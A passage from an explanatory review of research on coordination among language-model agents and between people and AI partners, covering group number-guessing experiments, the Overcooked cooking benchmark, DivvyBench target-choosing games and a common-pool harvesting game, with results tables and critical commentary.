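Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups for each model and prompt.

| | Plain | Persona | Think-of-others |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Groups that succeeded** | | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 | 51% | 71% | 58% |
| **Groups whose agents differed** | | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 92% | 80% |
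| Llama 3.1 70B | 68% | 77% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64% | 77% | 86% |
| Qwen3 | 89% | 94% | 97% |

For the three stronger models, a gap of less than about 14 percentage points between prompts could easily be chance. By that standard, personas helped Gemini and Qwen3, but asking agents to think about each other gave no reliable further gain. Differences between agents were not enough on their own for the smallest model. Its agents differed in most groups, but they overshot in one direction and then the other, and nearly all the groups failed.

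Qwen3, a model that reasons at length before answering, had a different problem. After learning that 8 was too low and 9 was too high, some agents kept rereading the instructions and trying to guess what the others were doing, and never gave an answer. Their reasoning often correctly identified that the group was oscillating. Performance improved when Riedl added a line to the prompt telling agents that kept reconsidering a guess to repeat their last one. This in effect tells some agents to stay put while others move, so we can't tell from Qwen3's results whether it would have found that solution by itself.

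### Models that keep moving

Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, compared language models with the 2011 students, using the same group sizes and targets. The table shows the percentage of games solved within 15 rounds. In each cell, the first figure is for direction-only feedback and the second is for feedback that included the size of the error. The models reasoned step by step before answering.

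| | 2–3 players | 4–7 players | 10–17 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86 / 98 | 48 / 64 | 35 / 50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100 / 98 | 100 / 80 | 45 / 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96 / 100 | 56 / 72 | 30 / 45 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89 / 77 | 56 / 12 | 10 / 0 |
| Llama 3.3 | 96 / 48 | 76 / 4 | 15 / 5 |

The models did not always do worse than people. DeepSeek-V3 solved every game in groups of up to seven when players were told only the direction of the error. The comparison with people is less certain for these games, because the students' average times are one to two and a half rounds longer here than in the 2011 paper. The difference is clearer when players were also told the size of the error, which helped people in groups of every size but badly hurt Gemini and Llama. One likely reason is that each agent tried to correct too much of the error itself. If ten agents each lower their number by 20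 after being told "too high by 20", the sum falls by 200 instead of 20.

Maini and colleagues measured how strongly whole groups reacted. Their averages imply that when the sum was 20 too high, groups of people lowered it by about 15 and groups of models by about 28. This over-correction cannot be the models' whole problem, because a group that always over-corrected by that proportion would next be about 8 too low, then 3 too high, and would soon be close.

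The models also changed their numbers far more often than people did. When feedback included the size of the error, 4 per cent of students in small groups, 12 per cent in medium ones and 19 per cent in large ones kept the same number for an entire game. None of the models' agents ever did this. By keeping their numbers, these students left fewer people to coordinate, and they made up a greater share of the larger groups, where this was most needed.

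Several attempts to help the models did not work. Groups that mixed different models were more varied but did no better, and when told the size of the error, they solved no games with four or more players. When Maini and colleagues asked each agent in small groups to develop a consistent role different from everyone else's, and told the agents the actual sum, most models took longer. This is a reason not to rely on prompts like Riedl's think-of-others prompt to create useful roles.

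In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) let ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, see each other's past guesses in a version of the game with targets from 0 to 500. Groups tended to do better when agents could see more of the others' guesses, but who could see whom made no reliable difference (p = 0.79). The agents tended to move towards the guesses they saw. However, Ilami and Heydari scored groups on how close they came to the target, not on whether they hit it. Ten agents that all name the same number can always get within 5 of the target, so copying can earn a good score without solving the original problem.

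Training had a clearer effect. Maini and colleagues rewarded another model, Qwen2.5-14B, for repeating its previous guess and giving a sensible reason for doing so. Over the course of training, it went from almost never repeating a guess to almost always repeating one. Groups of agents from the middle of training, which sometimes repeated their guesses, often solved more games than groups from the beginning or end.

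The three-player example shows why a middling rate of moving can work even when all the agents are copies. If each player moves with a probability of one in three, one or two of them move in two-thirds of rounds, and all three move together in only one round in 27. The players don't need personas or have to reason about one another. However, the players who stay put change from round to round, whereas the students who kept one number for a whole game gave the others something steady to adjust to.

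## A cooking game: copying people or complementing them

Researchers often use a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* to test how well people and artificial agents work as a team. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) count more than 700 papers that use the game to study how agents work with partners they have never met.

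Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built the research version of the game in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two chefs share a small kitchen laid out as a grid. At each step, a chef can move in one of four directions, stand still or "interact" with whatever is in front of them. To make a soup, the chefs put three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 steps, tip the soup into a dish and carry it to a serving point. Each soup earns the team 20 points, and a standard game lasts 400 steps.

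The rules do not assign roles, but the layout of the kitchen affects which divisions of labour work. In Cramped Room, the first of five standard layouts, the players easily bump into each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, one player is closer to the onions and the other to the serving point. Coordination Ring is a narrow loop that works only if both players move in the same direction or one gives way. In Forced Coordination, a counter separates the players, and neither can make a soup alone. Counter Circuit is a longer loop round a counter, and passing onions across it is quicker than carrying them round.

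### Two meanings of imitation

An agent can imitate people during training, by learning to copy recordings of human play, or during a game, by doing the same thing as its partner. An agent trained by copying people may still complement its partner.

Behavioural cloning is training of the first kind. The designer records what people did in each situation and chooses the agent's policy, written π, to make those actions as probable as possible:

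maximise Σ log π(a | s)

Here s is a recorded situation, a is what the person did in it, and the sum runs over the whole recording. Suppose that in 100 similar situations people went for an onion 90 times and for a dish 10 times. If p is the clone's probability of choosing the onion, the likelihood of these choices is p⁹⁰(1 − p)¹⁰, which is highest at p = 0.9. The clone therefore learns to make each choice as often as people did, whether or not it helped, because the formula does not include the team's score.

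A best response is the policy that earns the most with a given partner. The designer needs a model of that partner, written π_H, and solves:

maximise E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T], where the agent acts by π and the partner by π_H

R₁ to R_T are the team's rewards at each step, and E is the average over many games. The agent receives no reward for behaving like anyone else.

Suppose a person always fetches onions and never touches a dish. A clone trained on recordings of that person will always fetch onions too. If the two play together, they fill the pot and the soup cooks, but nobody serves it, so the team scores nothing. The result depends on whose play the designer recorded. If the person had been playing with someone who served the soup, a clone of that second player would serve it and so complement the first person.

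A best response to the onion-fetcher will serve the soup, but it may also fetch onions. Suppose that fetching an onion, fetching a dish and delivering a soup each take 10 steps, and that the person sets out for an onion whenever the pot has room. If the agent only serves, each soup takes 50 steps, 30 for the onions and 20 for cooking. If the agent also brings one onion before fetching the dish, the onions take 20 steps and each soup takes 40. The agent therefore does better by fetching onions like the person for part of the cycle and serving for the rest.

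### Training with a copy of a person

Carroll and colleagues compared these methods in 2019. They recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and trained two clones on separate halves of the recordings, one to serve as a practice partner and the other to stand in for a person in tests. Agents trained by self-play scored highly with themselves but much worse with the test clone. A clone paired with the test clone scored higher than they did, and agents trained as a best response to the practice clone scored higher still.

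A poor score with a clumsy partner could be due to the partner's clumsiness. To check this, the researchers trained an agent directly with the test clone. Its scores are a rough estimate of the best anyone could do with that partner, and the self-play agents scored far lower.

Self-play agents had learned habits that worked only with a partner who shared them. In Asymmetric Advantages, they used one of the two pots and waited beside it while the human partner filled the other. In Coordination Ring, they kept going one way round and colliding with their human partner until the person gave way. The agent trained with the clone sometimes led and sometimes followed. However, an agent that started with a competent clone tended to let it do all the work, so the researchers began with self-play and gradually brought in the clone, except in Forced Coordination, where neither player can score alone.

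Sixty people then each played with one of three agents: one trained with the clone, one trained by self-play, and one trained in a small group of other agents. The agent trained with the clone scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage over the self-play agent was statistically significant (p = 0.01) but smaller than in simulation, probably because people learned to work around the self-play agent's habits.

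The researchers had removed 41 games that were incomplete or in which the person did not try to cooperate and instead, for example, got in the agent's way to see what it would do. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

The gap between playing with a copy and playing with a person appeared again in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, where McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) trained an agent by self-play in Cramped Room. Two copies of the agent delivered about 7.5 soups per game, substantially more than the agent delivered with people. Pairs of people improved steadily over 20 games, while person-agent pairs stayed at about the same level.

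### Whether an agent has to learn about people

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their result. A clone behaves more erratically than a self-play partner, so training with it exposes an agent to a wider range of situations. The benefit may have come from this variety rather than from the clone's resemblance to people. They thought this unlikely, but later work gives it considerable support.

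In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents separately by self-play and then paired them with one another. They repeated this with ten agents that also trained only with copies of themselves, but started their practice games from situations that had come up when different agents played together.

| Average score | Ordinary self-play: with a copy | Ordinary self-play: with another agent | Varied starts: with a copy | Varied starts: with another agent |
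|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Varied starts more than doubled the score with unfamiliar partners in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most failures come from situations the agent has never seen, rather than from incompatible ways of coordinating. The results in Forced Coordination fit this conclusion best, because the gap between familiar and unfamiliar partners nearly disappeared. In Coordination Ring, agents still scored 71 points lower with unfamiliar partners, and incompatible habits, such as going round in opposite directions, may explain part of that. All the unfamiliar partners were artificial, so the table does not show how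 the agents would have done with people.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, did run tests with people. They trained 32 agents by self-play and saved each one before training, halfway through and at the end. They then trained a new agent as a best response to the whole collection, a method called Fictitious Co-Play. The formula is the same as before, except that the agent's score is now averaged over many partners. Agents trained separately develop different habits, and the early versions stand in for beginners.

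In games with 114 people, this agent delivered more soups than agents trained by self-play or with a cloned human, and people preferred it to both. Without the early versions, its average with a test clone fell from 10.6 deliveries to 4.7. But Strouse and colleagues had only five recorded games per kitchen and used half of them to make the cloned practice partner. The comparison therefore shows that a varied set of artificial partners can beat a poor copy of a person, and a better copy might have narrowed the gap.

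Carroll and colleagues had suggested training one agent in many different kitchens, which they hoped would force it to learn more general ways of coordinating. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) did this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, using a program that generates kitchens. Their agent practised only with itself and never in the standard kitchens, but in two of them, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, it scored higher with people than a Fictitious Co-Play agent that had trained in those kitchens.

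### Adjusting to a partner's skill and style

An agent trained as a best response to a varied group of partners has to work out, during the game, which kind of partner it has. Zhang and colleagues combined varied partners with varied kitchens and also trained their agent to predict the next state of the kitchen. To do this well, the agent has to anticipate its partner's move.

In Coordination Ring, the better pot for an onion can depend on what the partner is likely to do next. In one situation, the agent is holding an onion, the upper pot contains two onions, and the nearer pot on the right contains one. With a well-trained partner, the agent tends to use the nearer pot, which saves time if the partner brings the next onion. With a partner from an early stage of training, it tends to use the upper pot, where its onion is the third and starts a soup cooking.

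Zhang and colleagues could also infer a partner's stage of training from the agent's internal activity, and they could do so more accurately as the game went on. When 73 people played with the agent, the inferred stage loosely matched how experienced they said they were. The agent scored higher with these players than five other agents did, including Fictitious Co-Play and the one trained with the method of Jha's team, and the players rated it the most adaptable. The researchers did not test whether the agent's estimate of skill caused the better scores. Their other changes, such as more varied training, could also have helped.

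Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, took a different approach in May 2026. Their agent has two levels. The upper level watches how the game is going and picks one of six "skills" (five in Forced Coordination), and the lower level chooses the moves. In earlier agents of this type, the skills often ended up nearly identical, which left the upper level with nothing to choose between. The new method pays the lower level a bonus for making them different:

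bonus = Σ π(a | s, z) · log[π(a | s, z) / π(a | s)]

The sum runs over the possible actions a. π(a | s, z) is the probability of an action under skill z, and π(a | s) is its average probability across all the skills, weighted by how often the upper level picks each. With two equally common skills and two actions, if the agent heads for the onions 90 per cent of the time under the first skill and 10 per cent under the second, the average is 50 per cent and the bonus is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37. If the action probabilities are the same under both skills, the bonus is zero.

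The bonus rewards skills for differing from one another, whether or not they suit the partner. The upper level has to learn from the team's score which skill suits which partner. It practises with 16 agents of different styles and abilities.

Twenty-four people played with this agent and with one trained by an earlier two-level method, Hierarchical Population Training (HiPT).

| Average score with people | HiPT | New method | Gain |
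|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 80 | 118 | 48% |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 136 | 198 | 46% |
| Coordination Ring | 46 | 60 | 30% |
| Counter Circuit | 40 | 63 | 58% |
| Forced Coordination | 20 | 35 | 75% |

Ahmad and colleagues report an improvement of 22 to 47 per cent, but their averages give the larger range in the last column. The biggest percentage gain is the least impressive in practice, because it amounts to 15 points, less than one soup. The agent they gave people for comparison, HiPT, was also fairly weak. With a cloned human as partner, Fictitious Co-Play had beaten HiPT in all five kitchens, and the new method's lead over Fictitious Co-Play was between 14 and 55 per cent. The new method is probably an improvement, but a test with people against Fictitious Co-Play would show more clearly how large it is.

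### What people want from a partner

All these methods train an agent to raise the team's score, but people may care about other things. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a kitchen that also has tomatoes. Tomato soup takes extra moves, so agents trained only for points learn to cook with onions. If a person dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup, an agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play spoils the plan.

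The problem in this example is the reward, which leaves out something the person cares about. A best response is only as good as the reward it maximises, so the objection does not count against best responses in general. Strouse and colleagues accept that their method would produce poor partners if the reward did not match how people approach the task.

In several experiments, people's preferences did not match the scores. People in Strouse's study delivered about as many soups with an agent trained with a clone as with one trained in a group of agents, but they preferred the agent trained with a clone. In the study by Jha and colleagues, which had 80 participants, the highest-scoring agent had trained in the test kitchens with a partly random partner, but people gave better ratings to the agents that had trained across many kitchens. One of these had the fewest collisions with people, and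 the researchers noticed that it tended to get out of the way even when this lowered the score.

Still, people do care about the score. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) found that each extra soup clearly raised people's ratings of their partner. They then asked whether people also value control over what the partner does. During training, they gave each agent a shared reward of 1 for each soup, plus personal rewards for putting an onion in the pot, putting soup in a dish and delivering it. Each personal reward changed at random from game to game, and the agent could see its value. If the personal reward for delivering is −1, it cancels the shared reward when the agent delivers a soup itself, but the agent still gains 1 when its partner delivers, so it learns to leave deliveries to the partner. After training, a person can assign roles by changing these rewards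 with buttons marked "encourage", "neutral" and "discourage".

With all the settings at neutral, 59 people scored more with this agent than with a self-play agent in every kitchen except Forced Coordination. In a second experiment, 116 people played with three versions of the agent: one whose settings they could choose, one whose settings they could see but not change, and one whose settings they could neither see nor change. For the same score, people found the version they controlled the most effective and enjoyable. Compared with the hidden version, control raised enjoyment by about as much as one extra soup. Seeing the settings made a partner more predictable, but being able to choose them did not increase predictability further. When people could pick a partner for the last round, most chose the one they could control.

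Their choice of settings is more directly relevant to complementary action. In three kitchens, people tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, although other settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that people gave up some points for a predictable partner with a clear role. But after only a few rounds, players may not have known which settings scored best, and may have assumed that a strict division of labour would. If experimenters told people the average score for each setting before they chose, anyone who still picked a lower-scoring division of labour would be knowingly giving up points for it.

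People also seem to prefer some tasks to others. In their 2026 study in Cramped Room, McDonald and Gonzalez found that people who played repeatedly with the self-play agent began delivering a larger share of the soups themselves, with no change in the team's score. They may find delivering more satisfying than loading onions, or they may have noticed that the agent loaded onions reliably and taken the job that was left. An agent that delivers soups and leaves the onions to its partner could help distinguish these explanations. People who enjoy delivering should compete with it for the soup, while people who are filling a gap should start fetching onions.

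## Identical language-model agents choosing targets

Two cooks can divide the work partly because their situations differ, as when one stands nearer the onions or is already holding a dish. Copies of one language model that see the same scene and act at the same time have no such difference to use. In *Theory of Scene*, Liangqi Yuan, Wenzhi Fang and colleagues study this situation with DivvyBench, a game in which an agent's only action is to choose a target.

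### Balls to divide and balls to share

Two agents have ten steps to collect eight coloured balls. At each step, each agent reaches for a ball or waits, and both act at the same time. They cannot exchange messages, but each sees what the other chose on earlier steps. The team collects a light ball only if exactly one agent reaches for it, and a heavy ball only if both do. In other versions, the agents survey areas with drones or search rooms. Yuan and colleagues call the light targets "Competitive" and the heavy ones "Cooperative", but the agents are on one team throughout, so "targets to divide" and "targets to share" are clearer names.

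Dividing the targets is complementary action, because the agents' choices differ and together clear the table. Sharing a target is matching rather than imitation, because neither agent sees the other's choice until both have chosen. Imitation would not help them share, because if one agent reached for the red heavy ball and the other for the blue one, and each then copied the other's last choice, they would swap balls and fail again.

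A pair that coordinates perfectly needs four steps to collect eight light balls, eight steps for eight heavy ones, and six for four of each. One agent alone could collect eight light balls in eight steps, so a pair that runs out of time on them does worse than a single agent could. Yuan and colleagues ran 150 games of each kind, mostly with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mid-sized open model, with its extended reasoning switched off. The two agents' prompts differed only in the line that named one Leader and the other Follower.

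### How often copies can differ

A language model gives each possible answer a probability and then draws one. Copies with the same input have the same probabilities, so, as *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) explains, any difference between them has to come from somewhere else, such as random draws. If the agents ignore their labels and pₖ is the probability of choosing ball k, they collide with probability

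p₁² + p₂² + … + p₈²

This sum is smallest when all eight probabilities are equal, and it is then 8 × (1/8)², or 1/8. The agents therefore differ with probability at most 7/8. After a success six balls remain, then four, then two, so the chance of clearing the table in four steps is at most

7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 ≈ 0.27

The limit holds for any model, shared prompt or temperature. But it applies only to a flawless run, and DivvyBench allows ten steps. Two agents picking at random among the remaining balls would need 5.7 steps on average and finish within ten in about 98 per cent of games.

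More randomness helps a pair of agents divide targets but makes it harder for them to share one. Two agents that pick at random agree on the first heavy ball one time in eight, and would collect all eight within ten steps in fewer than one game in a thousand. Two agents that put all their probability on the same ball agree every time.

Without instructions about how to coordinate, the agents behaved much more like the pair that always agrees. At temperature 0, where a model gives its most probable answer, pairs never cleared the light balls, even when labelled Leader and Follower. They reached for the same ball, collided, changed their choices in the same way and collided again. At temperature 0.7 they succeeded in 40.7 per cent of games, far below what random picking would achieve, because their choices still clustered on a few balls. With heavy balls they succeeded in 96.7 per cent of games.

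That success depended on both agents seeing the balls listed in the same order. When Yuan and colleagues reversed the order for one agent, success at dividing rose to 94.7 per cent and success at sharing fell to zero. The agents had been taking the first ball on the list, so they chose the same ball when their lists matched.

Training does not necessarily make copies differ either. In *The Symmetry Trap*, Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues prove that identical learners in games that reward different choices stay identical as they learn, and end up choosing at random with the same probabilities. In the Go-and-Defer game, they would therefore miss the gains from taking different roles.

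### Predicting a partner that is predicting you

Two copies of the same agent may collide even if each predicts its partner's choice and responds to it. Both may predict "red" and choose blue. If they reason one step further, both expect the other to choose blue and go back to red, so they still collide.

In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had two agents play a repeated game in which they scored only if one chose A and the other B. An agent of depth 0 does not reason about its partner, an agent of depth 1 expects a partner of depth 0, and an agent of depth 2 expects one of depth 1. When agents could see only the partner's last choice, pairs of equal depth scored 0 out of 75, and pairs one level apart scored 75. Depths 0 and 2 also scored 0 together, because if depth 0 chooses A, depth 1 chooses B, and depth 2, expecting B, chooses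 A.

In DivvyBench, prediction worked better than this reasoning suggests. The table gives the percentage of games in which pairs collected everything, for the main model and three others. The "scene" columns are for the remedy Yuan and colleagues propose.

| Model | Divide: no prediction | Divide: prediction | Divide: scene | Share: no prediction | Share: prediction | Share: scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
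| Qwen3.5-35B | 40.7 | 72.7 | 99.3 | 96.7 | 86.7 | 100 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 48.7 | 66.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.7 | 86.7 | 100 | 83.3 | 93.3 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 45.3 | 60.0 | 98.0 | 70.7 | 71.3 | 100 |

With the main model, predicting the partner's choice helped agents divide the balls but made them worse at sharing one. Agents guessed the partner's next ball correctly more than 90 per cent of the time when sharing, but only about 30 per cent of the time when dividing, and seeing the partner's earlier choices did not improve this. Even a wrong guess can lead two agents to different balls, which is useful when the balls are light. When the balls are heavy, two agents that guess separately may guess differently, when both could have taken the first ball on the list.

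Results from the other models make this pattern look less general. Simple prediction did not reduce sharing on any of them, and on GPT-OSS-20B the pattern reversed. Of two more elaborate methods, inferring the partner's intentions reduced sharing on three of the four models, and testing hypotheses about the partner's strategy reduced it on all four. Prediction among copies therefore seems unreliable, and its effect seems to depend on what the model would have done without it.

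Studies by other groups disagree about how much it hurts a team when its agents are identical. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents run by the same model, one acting as a robot and one as a person, as they tidied simulated homes. Asking them to predict each other's next action lowered success in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 2 to 7 percentage points. Unnecessary work usually fell as well, and the researchers suspect that agents left jobs undone because they expected their partner to do them. Letting agents see what their partner was doing reduced unnecessary work for all four models tested. The paired agents were not exact copies, because the "person" could do things the robot could not, so their similarity may not explain why prediction lowered success.

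*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests language models on an old computer-science puzzle. Five agents sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If everyone grabs the left fork, nobody can eat. Agents that moved at random got stuck in 13 per cent of games, while five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, got stuck in 25 to 90 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst, but prompting it to think about what the others would do cut its rate from 90 to 5 per cent. A rule that even-numbered agents reach right first and odd-numbered agents reach left first cut the rate to zero and produced about a quarter more meals. Prediction can therefore work well among copies when they only need to avoid all doing the same thing. The rule did slightly better by using an existing difference between the agents, their numbers.

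### Reading the division from the scene

The scene method also relies on a label. It adds instructions that ask each agent two questions before it chooses. The first is whether the scene already gives each agent its own part of the work or they are all after the same targets. The second is whether each target needs everyone at once, only one agent, or several stages in order. The agent then puts the targets in an order that its partner could also work out. Both agents take the first target that needs everyone, and they use their labels to split the targets that need only one agent.

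In one recorded game, the red, blue, green and yellow balls were heavy and the orange, purple, pink and brown ones were light. Both agents began with red. When only the light balls remained, the Leader took orange and the Follower took purple. Marschner calls this kind of planned coordination relational. It needs no information about the partner's behaviour, since success hardly changed when the researchers hid the partner's past choices.

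Random picking would do nearly as well as the scene method's 99.3 per cent on dividing, though it would waste about a quarter of the steps, compared with the scene method's 15 per cent. Games that mix light and heavy balls are therefore a better test. Pairs using the scene method finished 99.3 per cent of these, against 56.7 per cent for pairs without prediction and 54.0 per cent for pairs with prediction. But a pair that took the heavy balls in list order and picked light ones at random would still finish about 95 per cent of the mixed games, so most of the models' difficulty seems to be in recognising that the two kinds of target need different treatment.

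Results from removing parts of the instructions support this. Without the question about what each target needs, success fell to 18.0 per cent in mixed games, 83.3 per cent for dividing and 76.0 per cent for sharing. Without the question about whether the work was already divided, success stayed above 97 per cent throughout.

The agents' labels also affected success with light balls. When both agents had the same description and a temperature of 0, the scene method cleared the light balls in only one of 150 games. Calling them A0 and A1 raised success to 92.7 per cent, and calling them Leader and Follower raised it to 100. The second pair of names may have worked better because "Leader" also suggests who should take the first ball. Pairs sharing heavy balls succeeded every time, with or without labels.

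Yuan and colleagues present the method as working without a predefined division of labour. Nobody assigned particular balls in advance, such as orange to the Leader, but the instructions state what to do with each kind of target. The agents therefore apply the designer's rule rather than inventing one.

Two copies of a model are very unlikely to disagree about such a rule, so pairing different models is a harder test. The appendix reports tests that pair the main model with each of two others.

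| Partner | Divide: prediction | Divide: scene | Share: prediction | Share: scene | Mixed: prediction | Mixed: scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 78.7 | 100 | 97.3 | 100 | 75.3 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 81.3 | 98.0 | 81.3 | 100 | 36.0 | 96.7 |

Prediction worked better when the main model was paired with Gemma than with a copy of itself, as one would expect if similarity between partners causes the trouble. But copies of Gemma also shared perfectly while predicting each other, so some of the gain may come from Gemma itself. With the weaker partner, prediction improved only at dividing. The scene method succeeded with both partners, and even when only one agent had the method's instructions and the other had no advice about coordination. Those pairs succeeded 100 per cent of the time at dividing and 98.0 per cent at sharing, though they wasted more than a third of their steps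 on light balls.

In an open version of the cooking game, where both cooks can reach every station, pairs using the scene method delivered 3.67 dishes in 50 steps, against 3.09 with prediction and 2.41 without either. Adding the two questions to the prediction method brought it nearly level with the scene method. In DivvyBench, adding them lowered prediction's sharing score to 68.7 per cent. The cooks hold and do different things, and the names Chef and Assistant suggest who does what, so predicting a partner in the kitchen is less like predicting oneself.

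The researchers who proposed the method also designed DivvyBench, but other researchers designed the cooking game and the shared-resource game that Yuan and colleagues also used. Each DivvyBench scene has the same eight targets in every game, so the 150 games test few different situations. The main model is far from the strongest available, and extended reasoning might have changed its results.

### Harvesting from a common pool

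*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced this game, GovSim, in which most models of the time exhausted the resource. In the version that Yuan and colleagues ran, five agents privately decide how much to take from a pool of 100 units. Whatever remains doubles, up to 100, and the game ends after 12 rounds or when the pool falls below 5. If each agent takes 10, the remaining 50 units double and the pool is full again. Each agent was told to maximise its own harvest over the long run.

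| Method | Rounds survived, out of 12 | Total harvest |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 3.2 | 155 |
| Simple prediction | 3.9 | 207 |
| Inferring the others' intentions | 2.0 | 117 |
| Testing hypotheses about the others | 5.6 | 262 |
| Scene method | 10.2 | 400 |

Yuan and colleagues say prediction can fail because an agent that expects others to harvest has a reason to harvest first. This explanation fits the method that infers intentions, but the pool lasted longer with the other two prediction methods than with no prediction. Many agents that did not predict made a different mistake, taking as much as the pool could spare if they were its only user. When five agents each take half of the pool, they empty it immediately.

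Yuan and colleagues removed the original game's conversations between rounds. They also left out a hint, described in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), based on the question "What if everybody does this?" The question suits this game because the best arrangement is for everyone to take the same amount. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) prove a related result. If exact copies reason that the others will do whatever they do, they settle on the best outcome that identical strategies can produce. In the pool game, this means they all limit what they take. With eight light balls, it means they pick at random, so the same limit of 7/8 applies on the first step.

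Kundu and colleagues also told models how similar they were to their partner in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where both do better if both cooperate but each gains by defecting. Six of the nine models went from never cooperating at 0 per cent similarity to always cooperating at 100 per cent. Their written reasoning was mostly about their own gain and rarely about their partner's.

Restraint in the pool game counts as prosocial because it benefits the other agents, which is all the definition requires. But an agent told to maximise its own long-run harvest should also hold back, so restraint could come from either concern for others or self-interest. When Yuan and colleagues extended the fishing version to 120 rounds, agents using the scene method kept the pool full and emptied it only at the end, as both selfish and group-minded agents would. Experiments on synchrony in people measured whether they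 were more generous afterwards, but no one ran this test on agents that had matched or complemented each other.

### Switching between like and unlike

People can switch between like and unlike responses when instructed to, as they did in the grip experiments. The DivvyBench agents were also given the rules, but without the scene method most of the models did much better on one kind of target than the other.

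The comparison favours the human participants, because the actor in the grip task moves first and only one response is correct. Participants never have to work out which of two people should change. They may also switch less completely with a real partner. *Simulating My Own or Others Action Plans?* points out that the studies showing flexible responses used a partner on a screen, and that people acting at the same time as a live partner imitated involuntarily.

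None of these studies had two people choose among eight balls at once. Because people have different habits, they might divide the balls more easily than copies of a model do, but find it harder to choose the same one. Some evidence on choosing the same thing comes from *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026), which tested more than 20 models on picking the same answer as an unseen partner. The models often did as well as people or better, and models from the same family agreed more than mixed groups. People did better on one of the two sets of questions, where the obvious answer depended more on culture.
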